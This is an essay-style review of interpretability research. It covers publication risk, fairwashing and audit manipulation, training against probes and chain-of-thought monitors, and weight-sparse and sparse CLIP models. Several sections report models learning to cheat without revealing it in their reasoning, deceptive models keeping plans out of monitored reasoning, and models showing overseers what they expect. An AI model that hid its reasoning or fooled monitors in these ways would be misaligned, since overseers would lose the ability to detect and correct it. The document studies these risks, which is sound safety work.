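Researchers can't take back a published finding if a company uses it to build a stronger model. Hobbhahn and Chan add that most people in machine learning care more about capability than alignment, or have careers that reward capability work, so a paper that reaches a large audience mostly reaches people who will use it to improve performance. They could apply the finding directly, get an idea from it (as happened with induction heads), or use an interpretability tool to speed up their experiments.

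A commenter replied that the imbalance in the number of researchers is a reason to publish. If a finding saves ten person-years of work in each field, it would move interpretability forward by about 24 days, given the 150 full-time researchers that Eric Ho estimated in 2025. If 15,000 people work on capabilities (an invented figure), it would move that field forward by about six hours. The finding would have to save a hundred times as much work in capabilities as in interpretability to speed up both fields equally.

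Few interpretability findings are likely to be that lopsided. A new architecture that needs a tenth of the compute might be, but a description of one more circuit surely isn't. If capability research is easier because there are many ways to improve a model, researchers who miss one will soon find another, so an extra idea adds little. Safety researchers have fewer promising approaches and may gain more from each new one.

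Some readers of the work could also change fields. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne pointed out that academics will publish something anyway, and asked whether safety advocates would prefer them to publish on interpretability or on capabilities. He thought his colleagues would probably choose topics that serve both purposes, but that this would still be an improvement.

Openness may also be necessary for good tools. The pseudonymous commenter 1a3orn, replying to Soares, argued that much of interpretability is software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small faults. In 1a3orn's view, people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a theoretical problem that one big insight will solve. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if, five years on, everyone could look inside their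 models fairly easily and did so.

Another commenter, James Payor, doubts that the understanding would last, because somebody would use what interpretability research taught them about current networks to design a larger and more complicated network that nobody understands. A related reply in the discussion was that a powerful AI built from understandable components may still be impossible to understand as a whole. 1a3orn's bargain therefore depends on tools that keep working as developers change the models.

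Secrecy has another drawback when developers do the research. If Anthropic's interpretability team withheld a finding from the public, Anthropic's capability researchers could still use it, while safety researchers elsewhere could not. Soares wanted a network closed to people trying to advance the frontier, and Goodfire's work inside OpenAI is in some ways the opposite. That work may be sensible for debugging training runs, but it does little to keep capability gains from a leading developer.

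### The defender's advantage

Hobbhahn gave a more general reason for optimism in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022). Hobbhahn thinks many interpretability tools help people who want to make AI safe more than people who want to make it powerful. Borrowing from biosecurity, the paper compares such tools to a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, which protects people without requiring anyone to create a new virus. Researchers who make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, by contrast, have certainly created a threat but may never develop the vaccine.

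Hobbhahn's main reason is that safety can benefit immediately. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, the developer can switch the model off. To make the model more capable, the developer still has to invent an improvement, even if the tool makes that easier. Researchers can also use interpretability tools on small models, and during training before deployment, so they don't need to build a more dangerous AI to learn how to defend against one. He also thinks interpretability is more or less necessary for alignment but optional for capabilities. Capability researchers can try a change and see whether the score rises, but a model that behaves well in tests may still have learned the wrong goal.

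The argument from necessity doesn't rule out the order Soares expects, because interpretability could be necessary for alignment and still improve capability first. Hobbhahn and Soares may disagree partly about timing. Hobbhahn imagines a tool that makes a network really easy to read, whereas Soares worries about the years before such a tool exists. The immediate benefit also depends on the developer being willing to switch off a valuable model.

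Hobbhahn accepts that the advantage doesn't extend to all interpretability research. There may be almost none when researchers understand one specific phenomenon very well, or when they learn enough to improve a system without learning why it improved. One of his examples is Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a general rule. Other researchers might build on that work to make models generalise sooner, and so learn faster. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it concerned toy models far from the frontier. Both thought it was right to publish the work.

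Another commenter raised a different problem with openness. A future model will probably train on much of the internet, including descriptions of the tools people plan to use on it. A misaligned model could learn from these descriptions what its overseers expect to see, and then show them that. A published tool could therefore become less useful for defense even if no capability researcher ever used it.

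### Deciding what to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend weighing each finding's benefit to alignment against its benefit to capabilities. They advise researchers to publish widely when the potential for capability gains is low, and to share the work first with a few trusted people and organisations when it is high. In intermediate cases, they suggest posting on a forum where many readers care about alignment, or releasing a preprint without promoting it at a large conference.

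Their own example of a finding with large effects in both directions is a breakthrough in understanding superposition. It could make language models far easier to read, and might also lead to transformers that need a tenth of the compute. Suppose that publishing it would bring forward the date at which people can align advanced AI by 12 months, while sharing it privately would bring that date forward by 4. Publishing then gains 8 more months for safety than private sharing. Suppose also that publishing brings dangerous AI forward by 24 months if somebody turns the finding into a much more efficient architecture, and by 1 month if nobody does. Private sharing has no such effect as long as nothing leaks. If q is the probability that somebody succeeds, publishing brings dangerous AI forward by an expected

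24q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 23q months.

All these numbers are invented, but they show how the decision can depend on q:

| | q = 10% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safety progress from publishing | 8 months | 8 months |
| Expected capability gain from publishing | 3.3 months | 10.2 months |
| Safety progress divided by capability gain | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Better choice | Publish | Share privately |

The break-even point is a q of about 30%. At 40%, publishing is still better than telling nobody (12 months versus 10.2), but private sharing is better than both, so a researcher who compares publishing only with telling nobody would make the wrong choice.

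Estimating q is difficult because a few findings have most of the influence. Someone who has published five minor results without causing harm has learned little about what a breakthrough would do. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that a breakthrough method for separating features is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight that decodes features everywhere in a transformer.

People also disagree about which technologies are defensive. The rule is a case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce risk. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States, which many analysts thought would make an American first strike more likely, even though a shield sounds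 defensive. Nielsen suggests that diverse, independent evaluators should regularly reassess whether a line of work reduces risk.

In Hobbhahn and Chan's discussion, Nanda says that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse the field. He would instead ask whether a result directly helps a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He also cares more about which projects people choose than about what they publish. Stephen Casper, another contributor, thinks researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. He also notes that most methods for making networks more interpretable reduce their performance, which would make those methods fairly safe to share.

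In their guidance on choosing projects, Shovelain and Mckernon say it is safer to study what an AI values than how it plans, because developers could use knowledge of how it plans to make it a better planner. They also consider tools that explain AI to people much safer than tools that explain AI to itself, since an AI that understands its own workings could improve them more easily. This second distinction is getting harder to maintain because researchers increasingly use language models to interpret other language models. *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?*, a short forum post, raises the concern about self-improvement for the whole field.

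### When the capability gain is the reason for adoption

People who think interpretability can improve capabilities see this as an advantage, because it gives developers a reason to adopt legible methods. They argue that developers who compete on performance will ignore a legible method that makes their models worse, leaving safety researchers to study models that hardly anyone uses. On this view, interpretability researchers who avoided anything useful for capabilities would have little influence on how companies build AI.

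Some researchers are deliberately pursuing such gains. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, urges the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. People disagree about how much capability incentives already shape the field. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under substantial pressure to help with capabilities, while another thought the team probably chose its research almost independently. A commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) thought capability incentives explained only a small fraction of interpretability's popularity.

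Hobbhahn and Chan accept part of the self-funding argument. If a breakthrough made transformers cheaper and more legible, they think that might be better than getting the same capability from scale and trial and error. But they expect that other developers would soon modify the new architecture by trial and error and make it less legible.

That seems likely if the gain comes from an insight, which developers can usually carry over to an opaque model. It is less likely if the legibility constraint itself improves learning, because developers would then lose the gain if they removed the constraint.

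People who fear acceleration need to show that an interpretability finding produced a large capability gain that ordinary experiments would not soon have produced, and that any comparable benefit to safety came later. A citation of interpretability research by the designers of a better model is not enough, because they might have had the same idea without it. Supporters of self-funding need to show that developers chose a legible method for its performance and that it remained legible after several rounds of optimisation. They also need a case in which reading the model led a developer to change or delay a release.

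## The view that rewarding legibility produces systems that only look legible

Both the hope that interpretability will pay for itself and the fear that it will speed up AI depend on people being able to tell whether a system is legible. This is hard to check because nobody has a verified account of what a large network computes to compare an explanation against. Developers, buyers and regulators therefore rely on proxies, which are measurements they expect to track legibility. A company that earns money or approval for a good score will look for ways to raise it, and some of those ways will produce cosmetic legibility, meaning a good score without a faithful explanation.

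A simple model shows what stronger rewards do. Suppose a developer earns r for each point of a legibility score, and can raise the score through real legibility, x, or through appearance, y. If these cost ax²/2 and by²/2, the developer maximises

r(x + y) − ax²/2 − by²/2

and chooses x = r/a and y = r/b. If a is four times b, appearance makes up 80% of the score. Doubling the reward doubles the gap between the score and the real legibility, but it doubles the real legibility too. So rewards don't necessarily make systems harder to understand. That happens only if raising the score does active damage, for instance by moving a computation to where the explanation doesn't reach.

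### How the proxies fail

According to *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (2025), a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the person and communicated well. Most proxies for quality measure how understandable or convincing an explanation is, or test its faithfulness on a limited sample.

| Proxy | How a system can score well without being legible |
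|---|---|
| Size of the circuit behind a behaviour | A small circuit reproduces the behaviour on the test inputs, while other parts of the network matter elsewhere |
| Score of an automatic neuron description (how well it predicts the neuron's activity) | The description fits the sampled inputs and misses other things that activate the neuron |
| Share of a prediction credited to named concepts | The concept values carry extra information that their names don't mention |
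| Readability of written reasoning | The model writes clear reasoning that didn't lead to its answer |
| Users' satisfaction with an explanation | Users like an explanation that omits what decided the outcome |

Descriptions of features have already misled researchers. *The Story So Far*, an overview of the field, gives the example of a feature that researchers thought meant "God". Such a feature might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to religion.

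Written reasoning can mislead in a similar way. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* found cases where probes could predict a model's final answer from its internal activations while the model was still writing out its reasoning. Stopping the model early saved up to 68% of the tokens (the pieces of text it generates) with little loss of accuracy. Someone judging the reasoning only by how well it read could not have told which part mattered.

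### Where the pressure comes from

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, can optimise a proxy directly. Suppose developers add a penalty to the loss whenever a probe detects deception. Training then favours any change that lowers the penalty, whether the model stops deceiving or represents deception in a form the probe misses. Developers can respond by keeping the probe out of training or, as McGrath suggested, by testing with different tools from those used in training.

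Researchers also apply pressure when they choose among designs. Suppose a team tries 20 equally legible designs, and its measure has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner will score about 9 points too high on average, by luck. Retesting the winner on fresh data removes that error, but not a systematic flaw in the measure. If the measure overrates descriptions that fit only the strongest activations, for example, it will overrate them again in the second test. The team then needs a different kind of test, preferably from people who had no part in choosing the design.

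Firms choose which explanations to give customers, courts and regulators, and may deliberately choose misleading ones. Precautions during training don't prevent this, because the firm can pick the explanation after training ends. Outsiders need access to the model itself to check the explanations, and the law should penalize misleading ones.

Companies can also have a commercial reason to train a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) points out that users really want to see this reasoning and that showing it builds trust. But a company that shows the reasoning needs it to be fit for the public.

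### Fairwashing

Researchers have studied misleading explanations under the name fairwashing, which means giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a legal loophole in European data protection rules, which called for explanations of important automated decisions without defining precisely what makes an explanation valid.

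To show how a dishonest firm could exploit this, they wrote LaundryML, a program that searches for lists of simple rules that imitate an unfair model but look fairer. It minimises

(1 − β)·error + β·unfairness + λK

where the error is how often the list disagrees with the model, the unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, K is the number of rules, and β and λ set the balance. The program produces many such lists, and the firm can show an auditor whichever suits it best.

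In one test, the opaque model used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Its rates of high-income predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with the model for 90.8% of people but hid more than half of this gap, reducing it to 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the original model and the least important input to the list.

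Individual complaints were even easier to answer. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the model had rejected and whose closest matches in the data showed a gap between the sexes of more than 5 points. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that reached the same decision as the model but showed no gap among those matches.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, a 2021 follow-up by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, tested misleading explanations on four datasets and several kinds of model. Explanations less than half as unfair as the original model still matched its predictions more than 81% of the time on criminal records and more than 90% on the other three datasets. They worked about as well on people outside the group they were built for, so an auditor would rarely expose them by testing a second group. One explanation of a neural network matched it 95% of the time and matched three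 other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time, so a firm might be able to keep its flattering explanation after replacing the model.

Fairwashing works because of the Rashomon effect. When many models are nearly equivalent, a dishonest firm can choose the most flattering one as its explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the range of unfairness among all explanations that match the model closely. If the range is wide, a close match is weak evidence about whether the model is fair.

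This kind of fairwashing is possible only when the explanation is separate from the model. If a bank made its decisions with the rule list itself, the list could not misrepresent them, which is a good argument for built-in legibility. But an explanation can also mislead people when every statement in it is true.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people the decisions of a model that predicted every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. One group saw only basic background, the candidate's profile and the prediction. A second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it revealed the model's rule.

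The participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest, and were more satisfied with the explanation. None of the 83 fully worked out how the model decided. The model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. The study was small and used a deliberately extreme model, but it shows that satisfaction can be a very poor measure of legibility.

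A seller can even lose trust by explaining a model clearly. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports studies with 818 non-experts. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mostly because they noticed the bias. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the chart so that people noticed less bias raised it by only 0.19, with little effect on how well they understood the model's decisions, but redrawing a chart is much cheaper than fixing a model.

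Auditors can query the model directly instead of relying on the firm's explanation, but the firm may then change the answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers auditors who compare the answers with what they would expect from their own data. The firm's best response is to change only as many answers as it needs to look fair. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examines an auditor who mixes in queries whose answers the auditor can verify. If the firm changes 5% of its answers at random and the auditor detects every changed answer to a verifiable query, 20 such queries give a 64% chance of catching the firm, and 60 give 95%.

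*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) calls this contest an arms race, and it now extends to language models. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) found that when several auditors pool their results, one dishonest participant can make an unfair language model appear fair. The proposed defence relies on the dishonest participant's reports coming to differ from its earlier ones, because it has to keep adjusting them to cancel out the honest reports. These audits can all check a number, the gap between groups, but nobody has an equally simple measure of whether an explanation of a language model is faithful.

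### The most forbidden technique

Many people in AI safety think developers should never train a model on what interpretability tools reveal about it. Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique". He thinks developers should train only on the model's output and use the tools only to examine how the model produced it, because training on the tools' findings teaches the model to defeat the tools. Developers would then be unable to see misbehaviour when they most need to.

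Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the same warning in 2022, arguing that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In March 2025, OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure directly on models' written reasoning, after an experiment in which a model learned to cheat without revealing it in that reasoning. Anthropic reportedly had the same policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, praised the recommendation but expects competition to push companies towards reasoning that people can't read.

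Others hold stricter or more modest versions of the rule. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reports that the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on detectors of bad outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees that it would probably be better to leave written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) alone, but warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could still keep its plans out of that reasoning.

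The rule is also hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how the written reasoning of several Claude models, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, became visible to the system that scored them during training. Unclear priorities seem to have caused this for Opus 4, and technical errors for Opus 4.6.

A grader that OpenAI used in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking also accidentally graded the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a hypothetical case in which the model revealed misaligned goals in a tiny fraction of those attempts and got a worse score only there. The model would learn to stop mentioning the goals, but its average monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of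 its reasoning had not changed. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely, but the example shows that an average score can miss the loss of the few passages that matter most.

### Objections to the rule

Neel Nanda disputes the blanket rule in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), written partly in response to criticism of Goodfire. Because all training rewards some proxy for what developers want, he sees no fundamental reason to accept proxies for a model's behaviour but forbid them for its internals. He also thinks a proxy doesn't have to be impossible to game. Training tends to take the easiest route, so a probe may keep working if fooling it is harder than learning the behaviour developers want. For example, training is less likely to teach a model to hide lies from a probe if the model can easily say "I don't know" instead.

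Nanda worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because these pressure the model to become hard to probe at all. If developers train against a fixed probe, they can probably build a new one afterwards. He also doubts that interpretability is ready to serve as a final test, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

A commenter replied that developers need a detector kept out of training. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning, and if that fails, the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad signs disappear, they have no deeper level left to check. Nanda answered that internals offer many different tests, and some may keep working when others fail. That is plausible, but developers would need evidence that the tests they hold back don't fail along with the ones they train on. The commenter expects companies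 to assume a useful method is safe until somebody proves otherwise.

Another response is to use a probe's score as a reward without passing gradients through the probe. This removes the most direct pressure to fool the probe, but the model can still learn to repeat whatever happens to score well. Hiding the written reasoning from the grader isn't a complete solution either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may also start writing safe-looking reasoning. That reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes two mitigations.

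Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), accepts the rule for ordinary language model training but offers human compassion as an exception. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see it. Byrnes concludes that the brain's reward system somehow reads their beliefs. Yet people don't generally escape the feeling by learning to represent the suffering in a form the reward system can't detect.

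He attributes this to the brain storing and updating beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs change mainly to predict the world better, so the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs it depends on. But in a language model, the same training process can change both the bad thought and the way the model represents it.

Byrnes doesn't claim this arrangement is safe. People find indirect ways around their social instincts. In a footnote, he concedes that an AI that happened to find a deceptive plan the detector missed would learn to repeat it. A commenter suggested limiting the reward's effect to the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such weights or whether developers could create them without hurting performance. For now, the analogy is a reason to study different designs, but it gives little support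 to training current models on probes.

### When legible systems sell on performance

When a model designed to be legible is also more capable, buyers are more likely to miss that it only looks legible. Someone who pays for 22% more compute to get a legible model has a reason to check that it is legible, but someone who buys it because it is cheaper or more accurate gets what they paid for even if its explanations are wrong.

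A model built to be legible may perform better because the legibility constraint has failed. If a concept bottleneck model matches an opaque model's performance, its named concepts may be sufficient for the task, or extra information may be leaking through them. Leaks that improve accuracy make the model easier to sell, so developers who select for performance will tend to keep them, even if they never meant to fake legibility.

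A company that can sell a model on its performance has less need to fake legibility. But if governments regulate legible models more lightly, the company still gains from having its model labeled legible, and most of its customers have no reason to question the label.

Developers could test whether a system only looks legible by removing the parts of its computation that the explanation leaves out and measuring performance again. If the model loses its advantage, that advantage came from a part of the computation that people couldn't read.

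## Do sparse networks gain clarity at the cost of performance?

Sceptics think incentives barely matter, because no developer will accept the trade-offs needed to make a frontier model legible. Sparse networks are a good test of this view. In a sparse network, most of the weights, activations or connections are zero, so a person has fewer parts to follow in any one computation. Skipping the zeros could also save compute, so sparsity is more likely than most constraints to make up for its drawbacks.

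### Guessing the right structure

John Wentworth doubts that designers know enough to build legibility into a network. His dialogue *why not just train for interpretability* opens with someone proposing a network shaped like a decision tree, because people can read decision trees. Wentworth answers that researchers already tried this with random forests, which combine many trees. He says the forests perform poorly by today's standards, and that interpreting them was much the same problem as interpreting a neural network.

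Wentworth thinks that the world divides into some categories more naturally than others, and that a network trained on the world picks up the natural ones. A designer who chooses an architecture for its readability is guessing those categories in advance. He compares this to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city, then adjusting a few streets when the map turns out to be wrong. Sparsity is a better guess than trees, and he agrees that the world has a lot of it. But a designer still has to guess which activations should be sparse, in which architecture, and what penalty to use. If any of these guesses is wrong, the result looks like a mess that gives little hint of what to change.

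A commenter compared choosing how strongly to push a network toward legibility to setting a dial. Deep learning works because a network is free to find its own categories, but people may not understand those categories. Slight pressure leaves the network almost as messy as before, while heavy pressure stops it from learning well. A setting in between may improve both legibility and performance, but the designer has to guess it correctly. Improving performance by constraining a network to be legible depends on such guesses, which may be why clean examples are rare.

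Another commenter had spent months making a DNA language model easier to read, and the results support both halves of the argument. The two strands of DNA carry the same information in complementary letters, and building this symmetry into the model made it train much faster. But biologists already knew about the symmetry, and the model's own categories were much harder to guess. The commenter had hoped to find one neuron for a known pattern of 22 letters, but instead found a group of neurons that each responded to one position in it.

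One of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse language models replied that partly correct assumptions still help. Sparse autoencoders assume only that few features are active at once. They could easily have found random patterns, but their features seem closer to real concepts than neurons are. His team added the assumption that features also have few connections with one another, and computations that had involved a huge tangle of features became simple. He proposes adding more constraints and checking each time whether the model becomes easier to read. That plan needs a reliable measure of legibility, and critics of his team's work have questioned whether it has one.

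### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had only about one nonzero weight in a thousand. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of others, which pushes training toward representing the concept separately.

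To find out how a model performs a task, the researchers prune it. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, every node i (a neuron or a single channel that carries information between layers) gets a switch mᵢ, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. A search then minimises

task loss + k·Σᵢ mᵢ

where k sets the price of keeping a node. The program doesn't set the activation of a deleted node to zero. It fixes it at the node's average over the training data, so the node can no longer respond to the input. The surviving nodes form the circuit, and the researchers usually required it to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86% in a typical case. Their measure of legibility is the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

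The clearest example is a circuit that closes strings in Python code. A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it records the type.

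Attention heads compare a "query" from the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, then copy a "value" from the positions that match. One head in a later layer takes its key from the detector and its value from the type neuron. It therefore finds the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit still works when the researchers freeze everything else at its average value, and the model does badly when they remove only the circuit. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit, so someone might have found it without knowing the task in advance. The circuit that counts nested brackets would be much harder to find this way, because its components have about 1,500 connections.

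Even so, the bracket circuit gave the best evidence that people had understood something. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models, which are ordinary models with nearly all their weights nonzero. Predicting a failure from the mechanism is a much stronger test of legibility than counting connections.

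### What the small circuits cost

Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same loss. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but increased the loss. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduced both circuit size and loss. The larger network has more possible connections, and fewer nonzero ones per neuron.

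That last result compares sparse models with one another, so although it may resemble the constraint route, it doesn't show that sparse models outperform dense ones. It also holds only the number of nonzero weights constant, while current hardware spends time processing the zeros too. Training on more text generally made the circuits larger even as it lowered the loss, so sparse models that performed better were not always clearer.

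Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in November 2026. In the more complex circuits, concepts remain partly spread over several nodes. One explanation the OpenAI team considers is that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful to a model, in which case some of the performance loss would be permanent.

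The team estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than equally capable dense ones. At those ratios, a legible equivalent of a $100 million training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. With the same training compute, the scaling formula with α = 0.05 gives the sparse design a reducible loss 26% to 41% larger than the dense one's.

In the discussion of Wentworth's dialogue, the OpenAI researcher called the estimate "quite pessimistic" because the team had focused on getting the method to work at all. For example, many neurons die during training and contribute nothing. He expects better engineering to shrink the gap a lot, though probably not to close it. The two sides disagree about the size of the gap, but neither expects developers to adopt these models for their performance.

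He thinks sparse networks are worth building anyway. A model 100 times behind the frontier is about one GPT generation behind, and he says it would be extremely valuable if aliens gave us a legible GPT-3, even without instructions for making another. On this view the sparse model is a scientific instrument, so the extra compute it needs matters little.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests avoiding the performance loss by training sparse models more efficiently or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. In an early experiment close to the second approach, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change across, the dense model became much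 more likely to close the string with a single mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect. If bridges work at scale, a developer could sell the dense model and keep a sparse one to study it, perhaps trained only on a narrow subject such as deception.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated OpenAI's experiment on simple English stories and mostly confirmed its main result that sparse models have smaller circuits. On one of the three tasks, though, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. The researcher also checked whether pruning was producing mechanisms that the models don't actually use, and found several signs that it was.

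A test with a nonsense task showed that pruning can produce a working circuit for something the model doesn't do. The original task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so real behaviour was easier to find.

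Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the model. In one task, an attention head attended to the person's name in the full model, but after pruning it spread its attention evenly over the sentence and the circuit got the answer another way. In another test, sentences named two people and the pronoun had to match the first. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite the second person's, and pruning often left only that shortcut. The shortcut fails when both people have the same gender, but the full model was right in 81% of those cases.

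One cause may be a step in the network that rescales activations. After pruning, this step can amplify a faint signal until a few nodes appear to do the work of many. When the researcher kept the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. Another interpretability researcher replied that he had seen similar problems in his own work. Someone who can delete any set of nodes completely can choose deletions whose errors cancel out. He recommends deleting random subsets, or subsets chosen by an adversary, so that a circuit has to work under many different deletions.

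Gao and colleagues at OpenAI anticipated part of this criticism. They say that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, under which researchers should be able to replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it normally takes, not just its average. They also argue that freezing nodes at their average usually makes a circuit look worse than it is. The replication mostly set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that this method was less faithful. The replication therefore doesn't refute the string-closing circuit, which OpenAI's team also checked by hand, but it leaves the 16-fold figure in doubt until somebody repeats the comparison with a better pruning method.

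Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning altogether. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python conditions to describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a condition f, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where f holds and calculated

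recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

where L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_∅ is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where f holds. A good condition recovers at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The condition also can't apply to more than half of the text. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

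| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model from the replication | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model from the replication | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models' relative advantage grows as the test gets stricter, which is good evidence that their legibility isn't just a product of pruning. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different weights handle one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

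The absolute figures are less reliable, because using a different language model to write the conditions changed the pass rates by up to 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The dense model from the replication has the same architecture as its sparse counterpart but no limit on its weights, so the two may not be equally capable. Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these may have a clear role that a short Python condition can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. For the weights that passed, the condition describes when the weight matters but not what it computes.

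### Image models that lost little

The best case for cheap sparsity comes from CLIP, a widely used model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image or caption into a list of numbers, and nearly every number plays some part in every list. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, made two changes before training. They lengthened the list from 768 numbers to 55,296, and they replaced negative numbers with zero. Fewer than 1% of the entries then stayed active. They trained two versions, the second (Sparse+) slightly sparser, and compared them with a dense baseline. These are percentages of correct answers:

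| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, average | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Fine-grained classification, average | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Classifying an object inside a marked box | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The sparse versions do about as well as the dense ones on classification, better on objects in boxes and worse at retrieval. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse features concentrate on the main subject of a picture, which hurts retrieval when captions mention several things. With only one trained model of each kind to compare, a half-point gain is too small to show that sparsity helps, but the results do show that it did little harm to classification.

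The comparison didn't match compute. The longer list adds 14% more parameters to the image half of the model, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether those parameters or the sparsity produced the gains. In a smaller experiment, lengthening the list improved performance only when the researchers also removed negative numbers, and removing negative numbers without lengthening the list made performance worse. So extra parameters can't be the whole explanation, though sparsity may help only by making them usable.

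The same experiment supports the dial argument. When the researchers imposed sparsity with a penalty or a fixed limit on active entries, most entries switched off at the start of training and the model learned less. Removing negative numbers instead let sparsity develop gradually and worked much better. Capping how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones also increased sparsity, but accuracy fell substantially at the lowest cap.

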